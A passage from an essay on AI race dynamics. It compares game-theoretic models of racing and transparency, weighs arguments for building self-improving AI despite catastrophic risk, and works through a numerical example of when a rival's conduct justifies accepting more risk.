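In this model, having more teams and more enmity between them makes disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowing more about the teams' progress. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions, while a team without this knowledge has less idea what it would gain by cutting them. If this applied to real companies, publishing measurements of their progress, as METR did for Anthropic, could make the race more dangerous.

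Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the reverse. In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. At low levels of risk, the firms always race. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and at high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

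The two results differ mainly because the teams in the older model choose their precautions once and can't react to each other. Real companies can speed up or slow down in response to their rivals, so openness about progress seems more likely to help than to harm. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also see exactly how far safety has advanced, while real companies would have to agree on that before they could use it to decide how fast to go.

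### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded the self-improving AI company Recursive Superintelligence, writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he takes the dangers extremely seriously and has lost sleep over them. He goes ahead partly because he thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. He argues that superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance, give everyone an excellent education and relieve the pressure on nature. By the break-even rule, benefits of this size could justify some risk, but he doesn't estimate the risk or say how much would be too much.

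Clune also hopes to use self-improvement to make AI safer. He and his colleagues have developed methods that automatically search AI models for surprising abilities and failures, which developers can then correct. This work is useful, but it doesn't require strong recursion, because people can use AI to find faults in a model without letting that model design its successor. His argument is therefore a better reason to build such tools than to allow strong recursion.

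His remaining reason is that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help build it. This has some force, because a project run by careful people may well be less dangerous than one run by careless people. But even if someone will build it eventually, another well-funded company may make that happen sooner, which would give safety researchers less time, including those at the careful companies.

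Häggström accepts that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" helps explain why companies race, but denies that it excuses them. He compares a company that reasons this way under commercial pressure to someone who always takes the selfish option in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He also recalls that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, that OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI in turn distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have sincerely believed that it would be more careful than the others, yet together they turned one project into four. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually make disaster more likely.

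A rival's conduct can't make a system more benevolent, so it shouldn't raise our confidence in it. The rival's conduct can change how much risk is acceptable, but only if going ahead would make the rival less dangerous. Suppose a rival has a 60 per cent chance of starting RSI, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if it does. If your company holds back, the total risk is 6 per cent. If your company goes ahead at a risk of 5 per cent and the rival gives up, the total falls to 5 per cent. But if the rival doesn't give up, and competition raises its chance of starting RSI to 90 per cent, the total rises to about 14 per cent, assuming the two projects would fail independently.

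A company that wants to lower its bar because of a rival should therefore have evidence that its own project would stop or replace a more dangerous one. Its low opinion of the rival isn't enough, since the rival probably thinks the same of it. The company could also publicly offer to hold back for as long as its rivals do, with outside inspectors to check. If r is well above 1, its rivals would have selfish reasons to accept. If they refused, the company would at least have better grounds for saying they would go ahead anyway.
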